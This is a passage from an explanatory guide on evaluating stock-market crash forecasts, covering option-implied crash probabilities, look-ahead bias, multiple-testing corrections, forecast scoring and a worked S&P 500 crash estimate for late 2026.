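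Martin and Shi correct for this by imagining an investor who holds the S&P 500 and values an extra dollar more after the market has fallen. Under their assumptions, the true probability of a crash is

(average of R² over outcomes in which the share crashes, counting other outcomes as zero) / (average of R² over all outcomes)

where R is the market's return as a multiple, such as 0.7 for a 30% fall, and the averages use the risk-neutral probabilities. The remaining difficulty is that options reveal how likely Apple is to crash and how likely the market is to crash, but not how likely they are to crash together.

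Suppose Apple and the market each have a risk-neutral crash probability of 5%, and the market returns 0.70 in a crash and 1.02 otherwise. The squares of these returns are 0.49 and 1.04. If Apple crashes only when the market does, its true crash probability is 0.05 × 0.49 / (0.05 × 0.49 + 0.95 × 1.04), or 2.4%. If Apple crashes only when the market doesn't, it is 0.05 × 1.04 divided by the same total, or 5.1%. The true probability must lie between these two figures. Most shares fall with the market, so Martin and Shi expected it to be closer to the lower one.

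The test covers the 1,044 companies that were members of the S&P 500 from 1996 to 2022. A crash here means that the share is at least 20% lower at the end of the period, and the figures are monthly averages.

| | Over one month | Over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that actually crashed | 2.1% | 15.2% |
| Lower estimate | 2.2% | 12.3% |
| Risk-neutral probability | 3.1% | 23.6% |
| Upper estimate | 3.8% | 34.0% |

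The lower estimate was close to the actual crash rate over one month and somewhat too low over a year. When the estimate was one percentage point higher, the actual rate was also about one point higher, and this was roughly true in each three-year period of the data. But the estimate explained only about 4% to 6% of the variation in which shares crashed and when, so most individual crashes were still unexpected.

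Martin and Shi then compared the lower estimate with flexible statistical models that could combine it with the risk-neutral probability and 15 company traits. The lower estimate made better out-of-sample forecasts. After 2008 the flexible models began to rely on the risk-neutral probabilities, whose high crash forecasts had just proved right, and kept predicting crashes that did not happen. The lower estimate avoids this error because its formula isn't refitted to recent events. Its one adjustable number, the investor's risk aversion, still involves some fitting, since it is set to 2 because that value gave roughly the best forecasts of the market.

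As in the industry studies, a high estimated chance of a crash did not predict low average returns. Over one year, the riskier shares even tended to earn slightly more, which is what investors should demand for holding them.

The sample has more than 155,000 monthly observations for each horizon, but it is weaker evidence about the whole market than that number suggests, because shares crash together even more than industries do. Each month has about 492 companies, according to Martin and Shi's slides. If their crashes were independent, the percentage of companies crashing over one month would vary from month to month with a standard deviation of about 0.65 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 4.8 points, about what nine independent companies would produce. Some of this variation reflects real changes in risk, but a single month still contains far less evidence than 492 independent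 companies would provide.

The test also mainly shows that the estimate separates risky shares from safe ones. The estimate works about as well when the test compares companies only within the same month, which removes everything common to the whole market. Knowing that a small technology company is more likely to crash than an electricity supplier is useful, but it doesn't show when both will fall.

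The formula is simpler for the index, because the market is perfectly correlated with itself. Under the assumptions, the lower estimate is then exact and can be calculated from index options alone. The results for single shares are decent evidence that the correction for fear works, which makes the corrected figure a better starting point than the raw option price. But testing whether the corrected figure rises before market crashes requires data on the market itself, and the S&P 500 had only four falls of 20% or more from 1996 to 2022. The last two, in 2020 and 2022, had little in common except their size.

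## Telling skill from hindsight fit

The S&P 500 has had so few large falls since 1996 that a researcher who tries enough indicators can nearly always find one that gave a signal before each of them. Such a record may come from skill, or from fitting the indicator to crashes whose dates the researcher already knew. A reviewer should first check for look-ahead, the use of data that was not yet available at the time of each forecast, because no later check can make such a test valid.

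### Data from the future

Look-ahead bias occurs when a test uses information that forecasters did not have at the time. It usually happens by accident. Suppose an index stands at 2,000 and its companies report earnings of 100, a P/E of 20. Two years later some of the companies restate their accounts, and the database now shows 80 for that year. A researcher who downloads the data today gets a P/E of 25. If the test signals a crash when the P/E is above 22, it now shows a signal that nobody could have seen at the time. Inflated profits sometimes come to light only after a crash, so revisions can create false signals just before crashes.

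Using an average over the full sample also introduces hindsight. Suppose a rule gives a signal when the CAPE is 40% above its average. The average was 14.1 from 1900 to 1989, so a forecaster at the start of the 1990s would have set the threshold at about 20. The average from 1900 to 2024 is about 17.6, which puts the threshold at about 25. The CAPE passed 20 several years before it passed 25, so using the later average makes the warning before the crash of 2000 look much less premature.

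Rolling windows leak test-period data into training less visibly. In *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress*, Mazumder and Mazumder (2026) trained a crash classifier on the number of loops in a cloud of points built from 500 trading days of S&P 500 returns. The training windows start in 2003-2006 and the test windows start in 2007 or later. But each window covers about two years, so the last training windows run to late 2008 and include the worst months of the financial crisis. Neighbouring windows share 492 of their 500 days, so the first test windows are nearly copies of the last training ones.

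A gap between the training and test data reduces this problem. Kriuk and Kriuk (2026), in *ORCA*, left a gap of ten days, equal to their forecast horizon. But they then picked the alarm threshold that scored best on the test predictions, so the results that depend on the threshold overstate the model's skill.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems that use language models, warns that a model can look strong when days are split at random into training and test sets, but do much worse when the test days all come after the training days. With a random split, a model can train on the Monday and Wednesday of a crash week and then be tested on the Tuesday.

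Some studies do not separate training data from test data at all. *Causal and Predictive Modeling of Short-Horizon Market Risk and Systematic Alpha Generation* (2025) reports that 95% of its crash signals were right, but the final model was trained on the entire dataset. The paper also reports 93 misses among 1,191 crash weeks, plus 240 false alarms, which would make only 82% of the signals right.

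Language models add a new version of the problem, because a model asked about the market of August 2008 may draw on training data about September. *The New Quant* (2025), another survey, recommends using only training data published before the date of each forecast. *Agentic Trading* describes a different approach, hiding names and dates from the model.

A severe leak produces results that are too good to believe. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) tests a trading strategy that was deliberately allowed to see the next day's return. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation, was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the evaluation period. *Beyond Volatility* (Liu, 2026), a revised version of the preprint on sectors moving apart, reports a ratio of 0.90 for holding an S&P 500 fund from 2020 to 2025. The strategy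 with the leak also got a perfect score on a standard correction for trying many strategies, so that correction cannot detect look-ahead.

Smaller leaks of future data are harder to spot. To find them, a reviewer can rebuild the indicator for a few past dates using only what had been published by then, and can also test the signal with a delay. Valuation changes slowly, so a month's delay should do little harm to a valuation signal. If the signal performs much worse with the delay, it probably contained future data.

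### Many attempts

Suppose a researcher tests 30 unrelated indicators on a history with four crashes, and each indicator flags a random fifth of all months. The chance that a given indicator flags at least three of the four crashes is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴, or 2.7%. The chance that at least one of the 30 does so is 1 − 0.973³⁰, or about 56%. If the researcher publishes only the best indicator, its record appears to have had a 2.7% chance of arising by luck, although the search had about a 56% chance of producing one that good.

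The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of attempts. With 30 attempts, the level drops to 0.17%. Predicting three crashes out of four clearly fails this test, while predicting all four has a 0.16% probability of happening by chance and barely passes.

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of accepting even one false result, which is harsh when several indicators may be real. Controlling the false discovery rate instead limits the expected share of false results among those that the researcher accepts. The usual procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with

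5% × rank / number of tests

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, here 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then accepts the largest p-value within its limit and all the smaller ones. Suppose a researcher tests eleven traits, five of which have p-values of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2%, 1.8% and 2.2%, while the rest are above 5%. The first five limits are 0.45%, 0.91%, 1.36%, 1.82% and 2.27%, so all five traits pass. Bonferroni's correction would accept only the first two, because it applies the 0.45% limit to every trait.

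Greenwood and colleagues applied this correction to their run-up traits, and at least five still predicted later returns. But the correction covers only the traits they tested. Most of those traits came from earlier work on bubbles, much of which had studied the same famous cases, such as 1929 and the late 1990s. Some of the searching therefore happened before their study began, and no formula can account for it.

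Attempts that resemble each other need a milder correction than independent ones. Many of Lleo and Ziemba's 24 versions, for example, were near-duplicates, so dividing the significance level by 24 would be too strict.

Trying another definition of a crash also counts as an attempt. *PCA-APT Stress Index for Market Drawdowns*, the first version of Liu's study, shows how much the definition can matter. It measures accuracy by the AUC, the chance that an indicator reads higher on a random day before a drawdown than on a random other day. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For drawdowns of 10%, the AUC was 0.60 for the stress index and 0.69 for volatility. For drawdowns of 5%, it was 0.47 and 0.46. Liu published both results, but a less careful researcher could have reported only the first.

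### Signals without crashes

Lleo and Ziemba note that people traditionally judged crash models by how many crashes they predicted, or by their effect on a portfolio, rather than by statistical tests. Lists of successes are still common. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025), a study of Iranian shares, lists 1929, 1987, 2000, 2006-08 and 2020 as bubbles to which researchers had successfully applied its model. Such a list leaves out the times when the model found the same pattern and no crash followed.

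A full record sorts every period into one of four groups. In this invented example, two indicators cover the same 50 years, which contain five crashes.

| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (signal, then a crash) | 4 | 4 |
| Misses (crash without a signal) | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms (signal, no crash) | 16 | 36 |
| Quiet years (no signal, no crash) | 29 | 9 |
| Crash rate after a signal | 20% | 10% |
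| Crash rate without a signal | 3% | 10% |

Both indicators gave a signal before four of the five crashes, so a list of past crashes would not distinguish them. But indicator B has no predictive value, because crashes were equally common with and without its signal. When indicator A gave a signal, crashes were twice as common as the base rate of 10%. This is only modest evidence, because 20 years chosen at random would include at least four of the five crashes 7.6% of the time.

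Histories of bubbles leave out the false alarms. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of US health-sector shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978. They then gained over 65% a year for three more years and had no significant drawdown until 1981.

Precision is the share of signals that were right, and recall is the share of crashes that had a signal. A model can reach perfect recall by signalling all the time. *Systemic Risk Radar* (Neela, 2025) tested a neural network on the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 crash. For the dot-com crash, the network's recall was 100%, and its precision and accuracy (the share of all cases it classified correctly) were both 61.3%. When a model has no misses and some false alarms, its precision and accuracy can be equal only if it flagged every case. The 61.3% is therefore just the share of cases that Neela had labelled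 as a crisis. The network also flagged every case in the 2008 data, where 82.3% were labelled as a crisis.

For COVID-19, the network scored 100% on all three measures but had an AUC of 0.000. Neela attributes this to the unusual nature of the shock. A simpler explanation is that the test data contained no calm cases. The other models' results imply this, since their precision was 100% and their accuracy equalled their recall. On such data, a network that always warns is always right, and the AUC is meaningless because there are no calm days to compare with the crash days.

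The record should also include the lead time, which is how long before the crash the signal came. Liu checked the 63 trading days before each of 14 drawdowns and found an alarm from the stress index before nine of them. Among the eight that also had a volatility alarm, the stress index's median lead time was 57.5 trading days, or nearly three months. But the method could not record a lead longer than 63 days, and a median so close to that limit suggests that alarms were often present at the start of the window.

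The stress index was above its threshold on 72 of 1,232 days. If those alarm days had been evenly spaced, about 17 days apart, every date would have had an alarm in the previous 63 days. They came in bunches, so the share of dates with an alarm in the previous 63 days is lower, and that share is the right benchmark for nine out of 14. The record looks much weaker day by day. A drawdown began within 21 trading days after 24% of the alarm days, compared with 13% of all days, and the index gave an alarm on only 12% of the days that preceded a drawdown.

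### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who gives probabilities needs a different kind of score, such as the Brier score that Roberts used, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Skill compares it with the score of someone who always states the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (base-rate Brier score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who only matches the base rate, and it can fall far below zero.

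Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a crash in each of 19 years and a 30% chance in one other year, while a rival gives 5% every year. If the only crash comes in the 30% year, the forecaster's squared errors add up to 19 × 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.68, and the rival's to 19 × 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.95. The forecaster's skill relative to the rival is 1 − 0.68 / 0.95, or +0.28.

| Outcome over 20 years | Forecaster's total | Rival's total | Skill |
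|---|---|---|---|
| One crash, in the 30% year | 0.68 | 0.95 | +0.28 |
| One crash, in a 10% year | 1.08 | 0.95 | −0.14 |
| No crash | 0.28 | 0.05 | −4.6 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so a single event decides whether the forecaster looks skilled. Even if the forecaster's probabilities were all exactly right, there would be a 9% chance of 20 years without a crash, which would give a skill of −4.6. The true risk would average 11% a year, more than twice the rival's forecast, yet the forecaster would beat the rival only about half the time.

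A forecast's skill score also depends on the base rate it is compared with. Mishkin and White's count gives a yearly chance of about 14% for a fall of 20%. After 20 years with no crash, the same forecasts would have a skill of +0.29 against a constant forecast of 14%, but −4.6 against a constant forecast of 5%. The base rate should therefore come from data before the forecasts began, because choosing 5% after seeing one crash in 20 years also relies on hindsight.

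A simple model is often harder to beat than a constant forecast. Schmitt (2026) used the returns of individual shares to build an index that estimates the chance of high stress in the US stock market one month ahead. Out-of-sample, the index beat a benchmark that used only the market's past return and volatility. That is a better comparison than a coin flip, though a month of high stress is not the same as a crash. For returns, even a constant is hard to beat. *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (Office of Financial Research, 2026) compared several families of methods that forecast each series from its own past, and none improved on the historical average for stocks, bonds or currencies.

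### Sliding the signal through time

Because signals last for months and crashes cluster, treating each month as independent overstates the evidence. A time-shift test preserves both patterns. The researcher shifts the whole signal series forward by a random number of months, wraps the end around to the beginning, and counts the hits again. After many such shifts, the p-value is the share of shifted series with at least as many hits as the real one.

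Suppose an indicator was on for one unbroken stretch of 120 months out of 600, and three of the four crashes in the data began during that stretch. If the signal months were independent, the chance of catching at least three crashes would be 2.7%, as in the earlier example. But if those three crashes came within 40 months of each other and the fourth was decades away, the indicator could have caught all three through a single coincidence. A 120-month stretch covers all three from 80 of its 600 possible starting points, so the p-value is 80 / 600, or 13%.

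Mazumder and Mazumder used a related test, shuffling the crash labels of their 64 test windows 20,000 times. Only 0.06% of the shuffles matched their classifier's AUC of 0.818. They warn that this result is too optimistic because the windows overlap so much. Sliding the labels instead of shuffling them would allow only 64 positions, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/64, or 1.6%.

The same method can correct for trying many indicators. The researcher slides the crash dates, repeats the entire search over all 30 indicators, and records the best result each time. This requires no assumption about how similar the indicators are, but it does not detect look-ahead. An indicator that contains tomorrow's price works only with the true crash dates, so it passes the test easily.

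### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster can prevent most of these problems by publishing the forecast before the outcome. One group did so repeatedly. Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, argues that investors who imitate each other make prices grow faster and faster, with quickening swings, until the bubble ends. The model for the price P is

ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α × cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ)

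where t_c is the most likely end date. The equation has seven adjustable numbers, and that makes it easy to fit. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tests it on simulated data and measurements from computer networks. When the data really contained the pattern, the model found the end date to within about six time steps, even 400 steps ahead. But it also fitted smooth curves without the pattern almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.996 and 1.000. A good fit therefore says little about whether a bubble is present, which is one reason to judge the model by its forecasts.

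In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues wrote each forecast in a document but at first published only its hash, a string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A public preprint server recorded the date. Six months later they released the documents so that anyone could check them against the hashes. They had promised to reveal every forecast, so they couldn't show only the successes.

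The first round covered four assets. Each forecast gave a range of dates with a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble.

| Asset | 60% range | What happened | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stalled; an 11% fall came about two weeks after even the wider 90% range | Success |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | 13% fall over 68 days | Success |
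| European corporate bond index | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had slowed one or two months before the forecast; the largest fall was 0.7% | Bubble had already ended |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | 12% fall, then a strong rebound | "partial success (or failure)" |

Sornette and colleagues fixed the dates in sealed forecasts but did not define success precisely, though they admitted they would have liked to. They judged the outcomes afterwards by the largest drawdown, the share of days with gains and the growth rate. A drawdown of 11% to 13% is weak evidence by itself, because an asset with a yearly volatility of 20% and no trend would have an average largest drawdown of about 15% over six months.

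Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, sealed a second set of forecasts that covered seven assets and gave four date ranges, one of them for the Nasdaq. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, named 27 bubbles in the third and largest set and gave dates for 25 of them. They scored the forecasts themselves on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 got the top mark for timing, and three got the lowest.

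At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data before the forecast, so the forecasts mostly rest on one worldwide event. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the 25 forecasts would carry about as much information as two independent ones. In 23 of the 25 cases, the 90% range had also begun by 10 November.

The researchers scanned thousands of assets each week. If they had also scored a random sample of those they did not pick, they could have shown whether their picks fell more often than the rest.

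No version of the experiment could have tested forecasts of great crashes. Sornette and colleagues wrote that these happen at most once or twice a decade, so reaching a reliable conclusion would take longer than an academic career. They studied moderate bubbles instead.

Committing to a method in advance works much better with more cases. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026) is a pre-registered study, with its plan fixed beforehand, of accounts on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid that had lost more than 70% from their peak. The researchers compared six settings of a detector on 1,025 of these blow-ups and 380 stable accounts, and considered only settings that raised false alarms on at most 10% of the stable accounts. They then tested the chosen setting on 990 other blow-ups. The S&P 500 has had too few crashes even to compare settings this way.

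### How many crashes recent tests contain

Machine-learning studies often report hundreds or thousands of cases, but most of the cases are days or overlapping windows around the same few falls.

| Study | What counts as an event | Events reported | Separate market falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazumder and Mazumder | 10% drawdown within 90 days | 10 of 64 test windows | One or two, plus separate tests on 2020 and 2022 |
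| Kriuk and Kriuk | 7% fall within ten trading days | 0.9% of days | Possibly only one |
| Neela | Large fall in a single asset within weeks | At least 61% of test cases | Three crises, each tested separately |
| Liu, 2020-2025 | 10% drawdown begins within 21 trading days | 14 | Three |
| Liu, 1999-2025 | The same | 55 | About ten |
| *Causal and Predictive Modeling* | Fall in the S&P 500 over five days | 1,191 of 5,423 weeks | Not a test, since the model had seen all the data |

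Kriuk and Kriuk tested their model on eight six-month periods, which contain about 1,000 trading days. At their base rate, only about nine of those days would count as crash days, and one steep fall could account for all nine because each of the ten days before it can qualify. The model used 206 features, including the absorption ratio and many other measures of correlation. It ranked first on a score that combines crashes and rallies, but a benchmark with only four volatility features did better on crashes alone, with an AUC of 0.763 against 0.711.

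Neela trained the network on the first 80% of each crisis period and tested it on the rest. The periods run from 1998 to 2003, 2006 to 2011 and 2018 to 2021, so the test data would begin around October 2002, October 2010 and March 2021. The market had already reached its low by then in all three cases. Neela says the model still needs to be trained on one crisis and tested on another.

Mazumder and Mazumder tested their classifier on later market falls, and it failed. Its AUC was 0.818 on the 2007-2010 data but 0.515 for the falls of 2022 and 0.009 for the COVID-19 crash, when it ranked the days almost exactly backwards. They suggest that the 2008 crash built up slowly while the 2020 crash had an outside cause, or that settings chosen for one period did not suit the other. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the failure. Reversing the indicator for sudden crashes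 would mean fitting it to a single case.

Even in the 2007-2010 test, the classifier flagged about 36 of the 64 windows to catch the ten that mattered.

Liu's longer sample gives the most useful result of the group. When volatility was low, a high stress reading raised the chance of a drawdown within 21 days by 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 12.9. In the 2020-2025 data, the interval included zero. Liu calculated the intervals by resampling blocks of consecutive days, which preserves short runs. But the 55 crossings of the 10% line came from about ten separate falls, so they aren't independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Volatility alone was again the better predictor.

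The shortage of crashes is a bigger problem for more complex models because they have more ways to fit the few available. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of methods for judging whether AI shares are in a bubble, raises similar concerns about newer scores that combine Sornette's model with measures of sentiment and hype. Researchers have to decide which past periods to label as bubbles, and a model can then overfit those labels.

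### A checklist for reviewers

1. Rebuild the indicator for several past dates using only data available then. Delay the signal and see whether the result survives.
2. Count every indicator, threshold, window and crash definition that the researcher tried, and correct for the total.
3. Fill in hits, misses, false alarms and quiet periods, with lead times. Compare the crash rate after a signal with the rate at other times.
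4. Score probabilities against a base rate from earlier data, and against a simple volatility model.
5. Slide the signal through time and see how often it does as well.
6. Count separate crashes, not days or windows, and work out how the verdict would change with one crash more or fewer.
7. Look for forecasts with a date and a definition of success that the forecaster published in advance, and give them more weight than any backtest.

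## Turning the readings of late 2026 into a probability

On Friday 4 December 2026, US stock valuations were very high, the market had recently sold off, and analysts disagreed about what would come next. The forecast below uses the figures available at that day's close. It demonstrates the method and is not investment advice.

### The readings

| Reading | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, record close | 7,818.95 | 6 October |
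| S&P 500, during the sell-off | 6,910.39 (11.6% below the record) | 20 November |
| S&P 500, latest close | 7,297.07 (6.7% below the record) | 4 December |
| CAPE | 40.3, the highest since late 1999 | September |
| Correlation between shares over one month, implied by options | 1.8th percentile of the past year | Early October |
| Correlation between shares over one month, from actual returns | 0.7th percentile of the past year | Early October |
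| Ten-year US government bond yield | 5.02% | 4 December |

The record close comes from The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026), and the December figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The 20 November close is calculated from the weekly gain reported in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The CAPE comes from Leger and the correlations from Dong Jing.

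Two of these readings are out of date. The S&P 500 moved only 0.8% in the month before 8 October, so it was probably close to its October level when the CAPE was 40.3. The index has since fallen 6% or 7%, which puts the CAPE at about 38.

The correlations also date from before the sell-off. In early October the index was near its record, but 85% of its members were more than 10% below their own highs and 17% had lost more than half their value. Ten companies had produced 70% of the index's gain since 30 March. At midday on 20 November, an analyst whom Lichtenberg quotes wrote that money was leaving technology and not the market, because the Dow was up, but by the close the Dow was more than 10% below its record. Correlation therefore probably rose during the fall, as it usually does. Sectors still diverged on 4 December, when technology fell more than 3.8% while five of the 11 sectors avoided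 a loss.

### Did the CAPE reach 40 in 1929?

In May 2026 Phillips, in *The Stock Market Is at a 40-to-1 CAPE Ratio*, repeated a podcast host's claim that the CAPE had reached 40 only twice before, in 1929 and 1999, and that a crash followed both times.

The 1929 half of the claim is wrong. Carlson (2019), in *Yes Stocks Are Overvalued. But by How Much?*, notes that the CAPE first passed 30 in 1929. Fortune (2024) reported that the ratio was higher in September 2024, when it was about 34 or 35, than before the 1929 crash. In Shiller's monthly series, a copy of which is on DataHub, the 1929 peak is about 33.

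Prices in 1929 looked even less extreme relative to a single year's profits. Crossing Wall Street's *How Overpriced Were Stocks in 1929?* uses Shiller's data to put that P/E at 20.2 in September 1929. The CAPE was much higher because profits had grown quickly during the 1920s.

Without 1929, a signal at 40 has one clear precedent. In Shiller's series the CAPE passed 40 in early 1999. The S&P 500 gained 20% that year and did not close 20% below its peak until March 2001, so a forecaster with a 12-month horizon would have recorded a false alarm. November 2021, before the 2022 decline, is a possible second case, but YCharts' *S&P 500 Shiller CAPE Ratio* gives 38.58 for that month, and only other versions of the calculation put it above 40. One or two cases are too few to estimate a hit rate, so the valuation evidence has to come from a broader signal.

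### The event and its base rate

The forecast is the probability that, by the close on 3 December 2027, the S&P 500 will have closed at least 20% below its highest close since 4 December 2026, in nominal terms and without dividends. That threshold starts at 5,837.66 and rises whenever the index closes at a new high for the period. If the highest close were 8,000, the threshold would be 6,400.

This definition excludes the fall that has already happened, whereas the usual definition of a bear market includes it by measuring from the record of 6 October. The threshold for a bear market is therefore 6,255.16, only 14.3% below the latest close, so a bear market is more likely than the event defined here.

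We can estimate the base rate by counting falls of at least 20% in the S&P 500's daily closes since 1962. Lleo and Ziemba list seven up to 2012, and there have been two since, in 2020 and 2022. Nine falls in about 65 years is a rate of 0.139 a year, which gives a 12-month base rate of 1 − exp(−0.139), or 13%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 23%.

### Updating on a signal

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with a signal. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and the signal was on before three of the five past crashes and in 30% of the other periods. Of 1,000 periods, 100 would contain a crash, and the signal would be on before 60 of those. It would also be on in 270 of the 900 periods without a crash. A crash would therefore follow 60 of the 330 signals, or 18%. With the signal off, the chance of a crash would be 40 out of 670, or 6%.

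The same calculation is shorter with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | crash) / P(signal | no crash)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 2 gives odds of 2 to 9, which is again a probability of 18%.

The weak point in this estimate is the hit rate, which is based on only five crashes, three of which the signal caught. The exact 95% interval for the true hit rate is 15% to 95%, and Bayes' rule gives crash probabilities of 5% and 26% at those two values. If the true hit rate were 15%, the signal should make the forecaster less worried. The estimate would be 23% if the signal had caught four of the five crashes and 13% if it had caught two.

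To give a single probability, a forecaster should average the plausible hit rates, weighting each by how likely it is. Suppose the forecaster starts out thinking the signal is equally likely to be useless, coming on before 30% of crashes, or good, coming on before 60%. Three hits out of five are 2.6 times as likely if the signal is good, so the chance that it is good rises to 72%. The average hit rate is then about 52%, and the crash probability is 16%, which is closer to the base rate than it would be if the signal were known to be good.

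### An estimate for December 2026

To apply this to the real market, we need a likelihood ratio for high valuations, and we can get a rough one from Lleo and Ziemba's signals. From 1982 to 2012, the 16 full-period versions of these signals were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random dates. Odds of 59 to 41 are 1.44 times even odds, so the likelihood ratio is 1.44.

| Fall within 12 months | Falls since 1962 | Base rate | After the valuation update |
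|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15% | 17 | 23% | 30% |
| At least 20% | 9 | 13% | 18% |
| At least 30% | 6 | 9% | 12% |

The six falls of at least 30% were those of 1968-70, 1973-74, 1987, 2000-02, 2007-09 and 2020. Applying the borrowed ratio to the 13% base rate gives an 18% forecast for a 20% fall, which matches the invented example only by coincidence. The ratio is a judgement call because it comes from signals that predicted 10% falls within two years, and those signals respond to recent rises in valuation, whereas the CAPE today is simply high. A forecaster who thinks valuation adds nothing would stay at 13%, and one who uses a ratio of 2 would say 23%.

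Roberts's crash equation offers a check, although it defines a crash as a 25% fall over twelve months. If the normal CAPE is 18, his figure for 2015, a CAPE of 38 gives a gap of 0.75 and a 3.8% chance that a crash starts in a given month, or 37% over a year. If the normal CAPE is 26.6, the average since 1990, the yearly chance is only 11%. Both are above his average rate of 8%, but the size of the increase depends almost entirely on which CAPE is treated as normal. After 1990, the equation also predicted crashes out-of-sample less well than the past crash rate did, which is a good reason not to adopt the 37%.

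The October correlations do not change the estimate. Researchers disagree about whether low or high correlation is the danger sign, so the fairest likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who believes in the low-correlation signal could now count three successes under the 10% definition but still only one under the 20% definition.

Even if the correlation signal had some value, multiplying its ratio by the valuation ratio would probably count the same evidence twice. A few expensive AI companies pushed up the CAPE and lowered correlation by moving separately from other stocks. Two independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the 13% to 25%, but one such signal would raise it to 18%.

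The November correction also affects the probability of an ordinary bear market. An index 10% below its record is halfway to a 20% fall, so if prices had no upward trend, it would have an even chance of falling that far before setting a new record. Only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 (33%) became bear markets, which is two-thirds of the rate expected without a trend. On 4 December the index was a third of the way to a 20% fall, which implies a 33% chance without a trend, and two-thirds of that is 22%. The forecast for a fall of 20% from the October record should lie between this and the 30% for a fresh fall of 15%, so 25% is reasonable. It is rougher than the 18%, because the interval for five out of 15 runs from 12% to 62%.

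### What other forecasters said

Most public forecasts in November included no probability. In ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026), David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs said the bubble was popping and had "much further to go". Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives & Co., said the selling was driven by panic and was not a sign of darker times ahead. Neither man gave a size or a date, so both could claim to be right if the market fell another 8% and then recovered, even though their views sound opposed.

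Charlie McElligott of Nomura, the strategist who warned about correlations in October, did not forecast a crash either. According to Dong, one of the trades he suggested in the same note was a bet on large technology shares that could help push the S&P 500 towards 8,000. Official warnings are often just as vague. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, but gave no probability. The S&P 500 rose about 16% over the following year, and on 20 November 2026 it was still slightly above its level at the time of the warning.

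Chris Larkin of E*Trade came closest to giving a probability when reassuring Lichtenberg with the count of five in 15. That count is a base rate for all corrections, and Larkin did not say whether this one was more or less dangerous than average. Leger also gave a number, but it was for sixteen-year returns.

A proper market forecast gives a clear event, date and probability, as interest rate forecasts can. Xinhua reported that futures prices implied a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates by a quarter point at its 8-9 December meeting. Anyone could check the outcome of that forecast within a week.

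Option prices can also provide a probability of a crash, but it depends on how the question is posed. Suppose one-year S&P 500 options imply a volatility of 22%, interest rates are 5%, dividends are 1.2%, and returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the chance of a 20% fall from today's level, before and after Martin and Shi's correction for investors' fear.

| Event | Raw probability from options | After the correction |
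|---|---|---|
| The index is at least 20% lower at the end of the year | 14% | 6% |
| The index is at least 20% lower at some point in the year | 29% | 17% |

One set of prices gives figures from 6% to 29%. Only the last figure, 17%, is comparable with the 18% forecast, and only roughly, because the forecast also counts falls from later highs and actual option prices usually include extra for protection against large falls.

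Option prices also react to falls that have already begun. In early October, just after the S&P 500's record, protection against a fall was cheaper relative to bets on a rise than on almost any other day of the past year. By 20 November the S&P 500 was 11.6% lower, and the VIX, which measures the volatility that S&P 500 options imply for the next month, had passed 30 for the first time since March.

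Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price is roughly the event's probability. The buyer of a one-year contract gives up a year's interest, so at a rate of 5%, a contract on an event with an 18% chance should cost about 17 cents.

### The cost of selling

What an investor should do given a crash probability of 18% depends on how much a false alarm would cost and how much a correct warning would save.

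Suppose shares return 12% on average in a year without a crash and lose 20% in a year with one, while cash earns 5%. An investor who moves from shares to cash gives up 7 percentage points in a year without a crash and gains 25 points in a year with one. Selling pays on average if

25 × p > 7 × (1 − p)

where p is the crash probability. The break-even point is 7 / 32, or 22%. At 18%, selling loses money on average. Out of 11 such warnings, two would be followed by a crash and would save 50 points in total, while the nine false alarms would cost 63.

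The break-even point is within the range of 5% to 26% from the invented example, so five past crashes are too few to show whether to sell. The break-even point also depends on the assumptions. If the market falls 20% from a high reached during the year, the investor may be down only 10% at the end of the year. A correct warning then saves 15 points, and the break-even point rises to 32%.

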